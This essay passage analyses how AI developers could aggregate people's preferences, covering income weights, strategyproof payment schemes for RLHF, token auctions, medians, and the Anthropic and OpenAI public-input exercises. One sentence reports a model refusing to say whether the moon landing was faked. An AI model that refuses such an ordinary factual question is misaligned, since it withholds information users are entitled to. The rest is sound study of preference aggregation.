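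Hammitt also discusses assuming that some benefit, such as a slightly better chance of surviving the year, is worth the same to everyone. Under that assumption, people who bid more must value money less. This would be of little use to an AI developer who wants to find out how much is at stake for each person, because it assumes the stakes are equal. Willingness to pay depends on how much a person values the benefit and how much they value money, and the developer can't work out both from a bid alone.

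Hammitt's objection is a good reason to treat any particular set of weights with caution, but not to leave weights out. An unweighted sum also rests on a judgment that a dollar is worth as much to someone on $200,000 as to someone on $20,000, which is harder to believe than either of the Treasury's exponents. The Treasury requires analysts to present weighted and unweighted figures side by side. A developer could do the same, so readers could see whether income had changed the result.

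Weights like these only correct the measurement of wellbeing. Adler describes additional weights that give priority to people who are worse off even when the gains in wellbeing are equal. These express a moral view about inequality, and a developer could reject them and still accept the correction for income.

Governments disagree about whether to use weights at all. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) allowed them in its 2023 guidance on regulation, Circular A-4, but rescinded that version in February 2025. It reinstated the 2003 version, which Hammitt says does not endorse weighting. In a memorandum of April 8, the OMB director also replaced the 2023 guidance on federal spending programmes with a version from 1992 (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

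An AI developer would also struggle in practice to find out people's incomes. Many people would rather not reveal them, and anyone who wanted more influence would have a reason to understate theirs. The developer could use the median income of each person's country or neighbourhood instead, but a student in an expensive district would then count as rich. Even accurate income figures can mislead, since a retired person with little income may have millions in savings.

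A developer could avoid asking about income by valuing everyone's stake at the same price. Adler notes that the US government does something similar when it values small reductions in the risk of death at the same rate for rich and poor. In the example, the average bid is $50, so A would win by $500 to $100. But this is a head count, which doesn't measure how much each person cares. It can also make poorer people pay more for something than it is worth to them. If a safety feature added $40 to the price of a subscription, it would pass a test based on the average value of $50, even though ten of the twelve subscribers would pay only $20 for it.

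### Putting everyone on the same scale

Whitfill and Slocum's rescaling is another way to remove the effect of income. If wellbeing is logarithmic in income, multiplying a person's income by ten multiplies her bids on every question by ten. The standard deviation of her bids also becomes ten times as large, so dividing her bids by it cancels the effect exactly, and nobody has to disclose their income.

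Rescaling also removes real differences in how much people care. Suppose two people each earn $50,000. One is blind, relies on a chatbot all day and finds tables hard to follow with her screen reader. The other uses it now and then to settle arguments about football, and he likes tables. She bids fifty times as much as he does on every question about the model's defaults, because the answers matter fifty times as much to her. Rescaling makes their bids the same size, so when they disagree about tables, their bids cancel out.

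Adler shows how such a change can reverse a decision. Moving from option x to option y raises Jim's wellbeing from 10 to 11 and lowers Sue's from 30 to 25, so the total falls from 40 to 36. If we multiply all Jim's numbers by 20 and all Sue's by 2, Jim and Sue each prefer the same option as before, but the total now rises from 260 to 270.

This doesn't undermine Whitfill and Slocum's own use of rescaling. They want only the developer's ranking of models, and they prove that multiplying all of one person's values by the same positive number leaves that person's ranking unchanged. They can therefore treat differences in the size of the sums that five annotators name as differences in units. If the annotators represented themselves or the public, those differences might be part of what the developer wanted to measure.

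Other methods of comparing people make similar assumptions. Hammitt describes a common method that sets everyone's wellbeing at 0 in one reference situation and 1 in a better one. This assumes that moving from the first situation to the second matters equally to everyone. Quadratic voting gives each voter the same number of credits, which also limits how much more one person can count than another.

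Rescaling is probably reasonable for defaults that affect most people in similar ways, such as the length of an ordinary answer, because people's incomes are likely to vary much more than how much they care about the default. It is a poor choice for defaults that matter enormously to a few people and very little to everyone else. A developer could handle those separately, for example by asking people how they use the model and how changing the default would affect them.

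### Stated and actual payments

Even within a single income group, what people say they would pay can differ from what they do pay, a difference economists call hypothetical bias. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) pooled 77 studies and found that this bias averages 21 percent. It was larger for more valuable products. It was also larger when researchers inferred the amounts than when they asked for them directly, which gives some support to Whitfill and Slocum's direct question.

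Overstated bids can affect the outcome only if the percentage of overstatement varies. If everyone overstated every bid by 21 percent, the ratio between any two bids would stay the same, and so would the winner. But suppose an annotator overstates a $1 improvement by 10 percent and a $10 improvement by 30 percent. She will report $1.10 and $13, so the larger improvement will seem almost twelve times as valuable instead of ten. Some people may also overstate more than others, which would give them extra influence unless the developer rescaled their bids.

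Whitfill and Slocum defend hypothetical payments because experiments often find that real and stated sums do not differ much. HM Treasury is more cautious, warning that survey answers about willingness to pay "can be unreliable" and that analysts should use them only when they have no robust evidence from people's actual choices. Such evidence is hard to find for chatbots. Someone who buys a Plus subscription shows what she will pay for the whole package, including a better model and no ads, but not what she would pay for a less flattering tone.

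*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) found that surveys can reduce the bias by warning people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, persuading them that their answers will have consequences, or asking them afterwards how certain they are. An AI developer could easily add a warning or a question about certainty to its labelling software. Telling annotators that their answers will affect the model is riskier when nobody has to pay, because it also gives them a reason to exaggerate.

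Another problem with the payments in Whitfill and Slocum's data is that the annotators were mostly pricing answers to other people's questions, because the prompts came from existing collections. A healthy student who prices a correction to someone else's medical advice has to imagine needing that advice. Her figure may reflect her sympathy for a stranger, her guess at what a patient would pay, or what she thinks the researchers want to hear. A patient would have a clearer idea of what the correction was worth to her, but her figure would also depend on her income.

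Collecting real money would give people a reason to think harder about their bids, and Whitfill and Slocum say they would do so in an ideal setting. But it would also tie bids more closely to what people can afford. An annotator who earns $15 an hour can type $50 into a box if she feels strongly about an answer. If she had to pay that $50, more than three hours' wages, she would probably bid less, even if she felt just as strongly.

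## Can payments make people report their values honestly?

If people say how much they would pay for the default they prefer but never have to pay it, they can gain influence by overstating the amount. Suppose a developer must choose between a direct default and a cautious one, and asks three groups how much they value their preferred option. Group A values the direct default at 6, while groups B and C value the cautious one at 5 and 3. If the developer picks the default with the larger total and everyone is honest, the cautious default wins 8 to 6. But A can report 9 and win. B and C can exaggerate too, and then the developer learns very little from the reports.

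A scheme is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Payments can make the choice of what an AI system is trained to value strategyproof, and researchers have worked out how to apply them to AI training. But richer people still get more influence, because they can honestly report that they would pay more. Some schemes get honest reports without payments, but they lose information about how much people care.

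### Why exaggeration pays

A developer can't prevent exaggeration just by refusing large numbers, because people can also misreport what they care about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people and two features of an answer, which we can call detail and warmth. One person cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer X has half a point of each, and answer Y has three quarters of a point of detail and no warmth. If both people are honest, X wins by 1 to 0.75. But if the first person claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the total for X falls to 0.5 and Y wins. She gets 0.75 points of detail instead of 0.5 without overstating how much she likes it.

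Exaggeration doesn't necessarily cancel out when everyone does it. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a proposal for combining answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about what self-driving cars should do in unavoidable accidents. The proposal turns each person's preferences into a list of numbers and averages the lists. Suppose 60 percent of people belong to one group and 40 percent to another, and the groups disagree on half of all cases. If everyone is honest, the minority gets its way in about 37 percent of the disputed cases. But the majority can win all of them by claiming to oppose what the minority wants, just strongly enough to cancel out the minority's share of the average. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever neither group can do better by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. They assume that the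 members of each group agree completely, which makes the result starker than it would be in a real population.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can eliminate nearly all the benefit of one published training method by overstating a preference about something that matters to nobody.

### Charging each group for its effect on the others

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, propose payments as a remedy. They imagine a developer that fine-tunes one shared model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city, because separate models would cost too much. Their "RLHF Game" has four steps:

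1. The developer announces how it will train the model and what it will charge.
2. Each group reports its number of members and a reward model that scores possible outputs.
3. The developer multiplies each group's average score for the model's outputs by the group's size, and trains the model to make the sum as large as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.
4. Each group pays.

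The scores cannot be negative, and each group's scores must either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1, so no group can just multiply its scores by ten. But without payments, a group that likes some outputs more than others can still gain by lying if its true score for its least favourite output is above zero. If it understates that score, training will shift the model towards outputs it likes better, whatever the other groups report. If that score is zero, the group needs a different lie, but Sun and colleagues show that a beneficial one very probably exists.

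To remove the temptation, they make each group pay for the loss that its report imposes on the others:

payment = (the most the others could have had without this group) − (what the others have with it)

Both amounts include the penalty for changing the original model. The rule extends a well-known one in economics, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment. In its basic form, with no penalty and no limits on the reports, it gives these results for the three groups above:

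| Group | Preferred default | Value | Payment | Value of the outcome minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Direct | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Cautious | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| C | Cautious | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Without B, direct would have won 6 to 3, and A and C together would have had 6. With B they have 3, so B pays the difference of 3. Without C, direct would have won 6 to 5, so C pays the difference of 1. A's report didn't change the outcome, so A pays nothing.

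Lying no longer helps any of them. A could win by reporting 9, but it would then pay 8 for a default worth 6 to it, because B and C would lose 8. If B reported 50, it would still pay 3 for the same default. If B reported less than 3, the cautious default would lose and B would miss its net gain of 2.

The same reasoning applies to any number of groups. After its payment, a group is left with its own true value plus the value the others report, minus an amount it can't affect. It therefore does best when the developer maximises the sum of its true value and the others' reported values, which the developer does if the group reports honestly.

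Sun and colleagues prove that honesty is each group's best strategy whatever the other groups do, and that an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. They also prove that the developer has little choice about what to charge, because for the usual ways of measuring the penalty, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal must equal this one plus a fee that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

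The rule only works if the developer's goal is a sum of the groups' values. Some methods instead train for the benefit of the worst-off group. A developer using one of them would need a different rule, and there may not be one.

### What the experiments found

Sun and colleagues tried the payments in several simulations. One used published scores for models that varied in helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Three groups, with 4, 5 and 3 members, each cared about one of these qualities. The group that cared about helpfulness overstated its size while the others stayed honest:

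| Claimed size | Value to the group | Payment | Value minus payment | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

When the group claimed to have 12 members, it got a model that was almost four times as valuable to it, while the total value for everyone fell by 42 percent. The group would have benefited greatly from this lie without payments, but with them the lie cost the group more than it gained. Claiming 6 members made no difference, because the simulated developer could choose only from a limited set of models and picked the same one as it did for the honest report.

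The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a small open model, for two groups that wanted different things, such as harmlessness and humour. They varied the group sizes and tried two kinds of lie, and each time a group did best after payment by being honest. On average across 100,000 simulated games with five groups, lying got a group a model it liked better but left it worse off after paying.

No people took part in these experiments, and the payments were in units of reward, not money. The experiments show that the arithmetic works when the training is only approximate, but not that a hospital's managers would understand the rule well enough to trust it. People who don't trust it may still exaggerate.

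Calculating the payments also takes a lot of computation. For each group, the developer has to train another model without it to find out what the other groups could have had, so ten groups would need eleven training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer could use versions of the model that it saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it could stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the developer owing money to some groups.

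The guarantee also holds only for groups that act alone. Suppose B and C value the cautious default at 2 and 1, so A's 6 should win. If B and C both report 10, the cautious default wins by 20 to 6. Either report alone would have been enough, so neither group changed the outcome and neither pays anything. A company could do the same by registering two subsidiaries as separate groups.

### Honest reports and unequal money

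Now suppose A has the same stake in wellbeing as before but ten times as much money. Since willingness to pay rises with income, A truthfully reports 60. Direct wins by 60 to 8, and A pays 8, which matters no more to it than 0.8 would have before. B and C pay nothing but get the default they didn't want. Honest reporting therefore does not give people equal influence, and in this case the developer chooses the default that produces less wellbeing, 6 instead of 8.

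A's payment doesn't compensate B and C either, because the developer keeps it. If the developer paid B and C for the losses they reported, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

The RLHF Game limits each group's scores and gives influence according to the number of members, so it may look more equal than this. But its proof that groups will report honestly assumes one unit of reward is worth the same amount of money to every group. If a rich hospital would pay ten times as much as a poor one for the same improvement, the payments will be too small to deter the rich hospital from claiming more staff than it has. The developer could check the staff numbers, but the hospital could still distort its scores.

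A developer could correct for income by giving A's reports a weight of one tenth. A's report of 60 would then count as 6, and the cautious default would win. To keep A honest, the developer would have to divide A's payments by the same weight, so that winning would cost A 80, more than its preferred default is worth to it. This works only if A can't influence its own weight, for example by understating its income.

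### Bidding for the next word

Payments can also influence a model's output without any training. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) presents an auction that fills a space set aside for commercial content. Each advertiser submits a bid and uses its own language model.

A language model writes by giving every possible next word (strictly, every token) a probability and then picking one at random. The auction mixes the advertisers' probabilities in proportion to their bids:

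probability of a word = Σ (bid × probability in that bidder's model) / Σ bids

Suppose an airline's model gives "fly" a probability of 80 percent and "stay" 20 percent, while a resort's model gives "fly" 10 percent and "stay" 90 percent. If the airline bids 3 and the resort bids 1, "fly" gets (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1) / 4, or 62.5 percent. The auctioneer picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

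An advertiser pays only if its bid changed the word, and then it pays the smallest bid that would have been enough to change it. Suppose the auctioneer draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "fly" if the number is below the probability of "fly". If it draws 0.45, it writes "fly". The airline needed a bid of only 1 to raise the probability to 0.45, so it pays 1 instead of 3. If the auctioneer draws 0.05, the airline pays nothing, because "fly" would have won with a bid of zero. If it draws 0.7, it writes "stay" and the airline pays nothing.

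Dütting and colleagues prove that a higher bid never moves any word's probability further from what the bidder wants, and that bidders pay more only when they get a closer match. The researchers don't need to know what any finished text is worth to an advertiser, which would be hard to find out.

They demonstrated the auction on a modified version of Google's Bard, with ads for a fictional Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. The ads mentioned both companies when the airline made between 40 and 75 percent of the total bids, and only the resort when the airline's share fell to 25 percent. When the bidders were two competing hotels, the ads usually named only one. When the bids were nearly equal, the auction produced ads for a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was a bidder.

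The auction assumes that advertisers submit models that reflect what they want. Dütting and colleagues think that an advertiser could hardly improve a whole text by distorting its word probabilities, but Sun and colleagues object that this leaves the problem of misreported preferences unsolved. An advertiser can save money by lying about a single word. If the airline submitted a model that gave "fly" a probability of 100 percent, it could cut its bid from 3 to 1.4 and still get the same 62.5 percent chance of "fly" appearing. Its average payment would fall from about 0.45 to 0.26. It is less clear whether such tricks would work for a whole advertisement, since each word affects the next. A later auction by Soumalias and colleagues is designed to reward honest preferences as well.

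Under idealised conditions, mixing the probabilities as above also gives the same result as training one model on the bidders' data in proportion to their bids. A second version of the auction mixes the logarithms of the probabilities, which matches RLHF with a reward that averages the bidders' rewards in proportion to their bids. This version has weaker incentives, however, because it lacks the guarantee about higher bids. Raising a bid can move some words' probabilities the wrong way.

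Neither version includes the reader's interests in its calculation. An advertiser that wants a misleading sentence gets the same influence for the same bid as one that wants an accurate sentence. That may be tolerable in a space that everyone knows is an advertisement, but it would be a poor way to choose a default for ordinary answers. Bidding on every word is also less practical because, as *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) points out, it takes more communication than bidding once on a finished text.

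### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications and look for ways to get honest reports without them. But with k annotators, any method that is fully strategyproof without payments may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total. For 40 annotators, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, that would be 2.5 percent.

The proof uses a theorem about voting, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule is bad when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and the second is bad when nobody likes either option. These are worst cases, and the results might be much better for an ordinary group of annotators.

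To do better in general, the researchers add assumptions and settle for a scheme that is approximately strategyproof. It uses the median, the middle value when we put the reports in order. If we count support for direct as positive and for cautious as negative, the three groups report +6, −5 and −3. The median is −3, so cautious wins. If A reports +60, the median is still −3, so neither exaggeration nor wealth changes the outcome here.

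During training, the developer uses each annotator's labels to estimate how much she values each feature of an answer, such as detail or warmth, with a margin of error. The developer then takes the median across annotators for each feature separately. Because the estimates are uncertain, the medians could fall anywhere within a range, and the developer picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

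An annotator may still gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. The limit on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of labels she provides, so four times as many labels halve it. Her labels also have to cover every kind of behaviour the model might end up with, not just good behaviour, because a lie could push the model in any direction.

The method loses accuracy in two ways, even if everyone is honest. First, it uses a median instead of an average, though the resulting error shrinks as the number of annotators grows. Second, the estimates contain errors, and the upper limit that Kleine Buening and colleagues prove for the resulting loss grows with the number of annotators. To keep that limit constant with twice as many annotators, each would have to provide four times as many labels, or eight times as many in total. This might not appeal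 to a developer that usually buys one judgment per comparison to save money.

The median also ignores how strongly people at the extremes feel. If A's 60 reflected a real need instead of wealth, the median would still be −3.

The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The annotators must be representative of the population, and each person's values must be a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows. The developer must also be able to adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. Real features often conflict. For example, a model can't make an answer much shorter and keep every detail. The proofs don't cover such cases. The case for the method is theoretical, so it would be useful to test how much accuracy it loses with real annotators.

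### Picking one person at random

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler scheme called random dictatorship. The developer draws one person at random and uses the model that this person would like best. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if the developer draws her, and then she gets what she asked for. If everyone is equally likely to be drawn, everyone also has equal influence. In the example, direct wins a third of the time whether A reports 6 or 60.

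Few developers would let one randomly chosen user decide how a product answers every question, and they wouldn't have to. Drawing a new person for each question gives everyone the same expected result as drawing one person for all questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce this result exactly or as closely as the developer likes. If 70 percent of people want a cautious answer to a question and 30 percent want a direct one, the model can answer cautiously about 70 percent of the time. It can do this with the randomness that language models already have, though users might find it odd to get different answers to the same question.

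Ordinary RLHF can come close to this scheme. Suppose the training questions resemble those that users ask, and every annotator always labels a given comparison the same way. RLHF then produces a model that gives each answer about as often as annotators prefer it, which amounts to following a randomly chosen annotator and is therefore strategyproof. But real annotators don't always label the same comparison the same way. Someone who only slightly prefers direct answers might choose them 60 percent of the time, and she can gain influence by choosing them every time. Simple preference labels therefore leave some room for exaggeration, although much less than letting people type in any sum.

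Like the median, random dictatorship ignores strength of feeling. It does worst when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a very weak opposing one. The majority will nearly always get its way, and there is no limit to how far total welfare can fall below the best possible level.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using the recorded choices of 2,387 people from several countries who compared chatbot answers. They summarised the answers with 15 features, estimated each person's preferences and calculated how people would fare under different schemes. They did the same for choices about kidney allocation, food donations and the Moral Machine's traffic accidents. Random dictatorship produced less total benefit than the best possible on each dataset, but the loss never reached the worst case. When people's choices were highly consistent,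 random dictatorship also spread the benefits more evenly than the other schemes.

Some people still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. This happened under random dictatorship, under ordinary RLHF and when the developer maximised the total. The researchers could prevent it by setting a minimum for each person, but this lowered the average. The scheme with a minimum also does not guarantee honesty, since someone who wanted more protection might claim to suffer more than she does.

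These results also assume that people's values are weighted sums of known features, and that the developer has estimated them correctly. The data came from people who had no particular reason to lie, so the study measures what a scheme for honest reporting would cost but not how many lies it would prevent.

### Does any developer use these schemes?

None of these papers reports that a developer has used its scheme to set the defaults of a public model. One reason may be that developers don't need such schemes yet. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that misreporting is not a major issue for today's chatbots, but they expect it to matter more as AI makes decisions with larger consequences for people who disagree.

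This seems plausible for paid annotators, who usually have more to gain from guessing the client's opinion than from exaggerating their own. It would also be strange to make someone who earns $15 an hour pay to influence a model she may never use.

The temptation to exaggerate is greater for people who speak for themselves and know that the developer will act on what they say. For example, if a developer asked patients and doctors to choose how cautious its medical answers should be, both would have reason to overstate their case. Charging them would discourage this, but a hospital chain could afford to pay far more than a patients' group.

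## How have schemes that give each person an equal voice worked?

A developer can keep a hospital chain from outbidding a patients' group by giving each person one vote. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried something like this with about a thousand people. Ordinary RLHF doesn't give people an equal voice, even though annotators pay nothing to take part, because those who submit more labels have more influence.

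### Counting labels and counting people

Suppose one contributor gives a developer 900 labels and 100 others give one each. The first contributor supplies 90 percent of the data, and each label has the same effect on the reward model's scores, so she has as much influence as 900 of the others would. If she always prefers direct answers and the other 100 people all prefer cautious ones, the usual formula still scores direct answers 2.2 points higher.

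The developer could divide the weight of each label by the number of labels its contributor gave. The first contributor's 900 labels would then together count as much as one label from anyone else, and cautious answers would lead by 4.6 points. But the developer would have paid for 1,000 labels and learned little more than it could have from 101.

Reweighting also helps only where several people judge the same or similar answers. If the first contributor is the only person who labels medical questions, the reward model will learn her judgments on medicine whatever her weight. OpenAI usually had one annotator judge each comparison for InstructGPT, so reweighting alone would have changed little.

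Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, sets out conditions under which pooled labels would represent a population. Each label has to come from a randomly chosen person, on an issue drawn at random in proportion to its importance. With enough such labels, following the majority on yes-or-no issues matches what people want almost as well as possible. The contributor with 900 labels violates the first condition. Whether the second holds depends on the developer's choice of prompts, because a topic with twice as many prompts counts twice as much.

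### What equal votes can still get wrong

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the usual way of fitting a reward model can fail two basic standards for voting, even when every person submits one complete ranking. The first standard is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher score. The second is that if a ranking matches the majority preference on every pair of answers, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it should do so.

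Suppose a reward model scores answers on only two features, detail and warmth, and gives each a fixed weight. A hundred people rank six answers, made up of three pairs of near-copies. The figures are adapted from the proof.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Rank given by 80 people | Rank given by 20 people | Reward model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| A2 | 2.9 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
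| B1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B2 | 1.9 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| C2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

All 100 people prefer C2 to C1, but the reward model ranks C1 higher. Most of the comparisons are between very different answers, and the model fits those best with a weight of about 0.9 for detail and 0.1 for warmth. C2 has slightly less detail than C1, so the model gives it a lower score.

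Real reward models use far more than two features, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice. Their alternative rule counts how many other answers each answer beats by a majority. It then ranks the answers with the most wins as high as the reward model's features allow, without ever overriding a unanimous preference. In the example, it would return the same ranking as the 80. The rule would need to weight the data by person, because in pooled data the contributor with 900 labels would be a majority on her own.

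Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average welfare a developer can lose by learning only from people's comparisons between answers. Suppose 20 percent of users would gain 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while 80 percent would gain 0.1 from any answer except A. A produces an average gain of 0.2, and every other answer produces 0.08. People's choices are somewhat random, and more so when they care little about the difference. If the 20 percent pick A 99 percent of the time and the 80 percent reject it only 62 percent of the time, A wins about half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. A developer who sees only these results can't tell that A's average gain is 2.5 times that of any other answer.

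Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person gives one label, no method can rule out a loss of about this size. The worst-case loss under RLHF is larger, especially when training has to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, as it usually does. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, keeps the worst-case loss as small as possible with or without that constraint. It trains the model to give a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons.

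These results already assume that everyone gives the same number of labels, so weighting by person would not recover the loss and could add to it. If the 20 percent cared enough to label five times as often as everyone else, A would win 72 percent of its comparisons in the pooled data, and the developer would correctly choose it. Weighting each person equally would return A to 50 percent. But people may label a lot because they need the money, so the number of labels is an unreliable guide to how much someone cares.

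A developer can reduce the loss by answering different groups differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed a method that learns from one label per person and extends the best possible guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using simulated comparisons. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees would have been 28 percent better than the result of Nash learning, but only 8 percent better than the result of their method. With this approach, however, users no longer share one default, and the developer has to know which groups each user belongs to.

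### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to train a model on rules written by the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults for the project (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but may not have been by race, which the recruiter could not track. The researchers screened out anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

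Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that this kind of training could not implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

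Everyone's vote counted, and software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, rather than by adding up all the votes. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement supported by 90 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one scores 0.45. A statement supported by 75 percent of each group scores 0.56, even though slightly fewer people support it overall.

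*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. This is partly right. The researchers set the cut-off so that a statement needed the support of at least about 72 percent of each group. The smaller group could therefore block a statement it disliked, but a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group could not.

The researchers chose the cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

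About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in which of these constitutions they used. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It did about as well as the other model on general knowledge (72.3 percent against 72.4) and maths (85.6 percent against 85.2), and paid raters found it about as helpful. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

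The public model matched every political group's opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. This is not necessarily a flaw, since participants had asked for impartiality, but it shows that a model can follow the public's rules without reflecting the public's opinions.

So letting the public write the rules reduced the model's ability very little. The experiment doesn't show whether participants would have preferred the resulting model, because the raters who compared the two models came from Surge AI's platform. It also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and much of a model's behaviour depends on how it does so.

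Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But it wrote the January 2026 constitution without public input, according to the political theorist Hélène Landemore in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Anthropic could have asked many more people than it did in 2023. In one week of 2025, it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it.

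### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in August 2025 with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants could explain their views in their own language, but they had to be able to read English, which most of the world's people can't do.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI generated three of the answers to cover a range of opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o. It then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time.

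This is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it sounds. The Spec is vague in places, so another model might have ranked the answers differently. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may sometimes have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing pairs of answers, two unrelated rankings would agree on about half the pairs by chance.

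The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a reasoning model searched for changes that would bring the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things the model missed, for example that participants would want an answer to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants* reports three of the outcomes:

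| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred |

Of these three, OpenAI adopted only the one that clarified an existing rule. It had a serious reason for refusing tailored political content. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and someone who sees no harm in a single tailored message might object to a million of them. But OpenAI could have put that trade-off to the participants and asked again, and it didn't. It didn't check the final wording with them either. OpenAI also says that public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec, so people had the least influence over the rules that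 users can't override.

In 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. Landemore advised a 2023 OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to develop ways of collecting public input, but she says the programme never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

### Who writes the answers?

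Whoever chooses the options limits what a vote can reveal. OpenAI picked every prompt and answer its participants saw. Anthropic allowed people to add statements, but only about how a chatbot should behave. Bachmann and colleagues would start with a collective decision on whether to build an AI system for a given purpose at all.

The options can be narrow even when nobody intends it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model writes only secular replies, annotators can't choose a religious one, and the reward model won't learn that anybody wanted it.

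To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country, and participants read everything in a local language. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers chose three of the answers to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values. One scale ran from traditional and religious to secular, and another from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression.

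People's scores varied widely in every country, with the average near the middle of both scales. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41 percent of people's scores. The tilt was usually weaker in the other languages, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and security-minded answers. The 41 percent is approximate because another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' between 80 and 91 percent of the time. However, the pattern across all 21 models is too consistent to be explained by classification errors.

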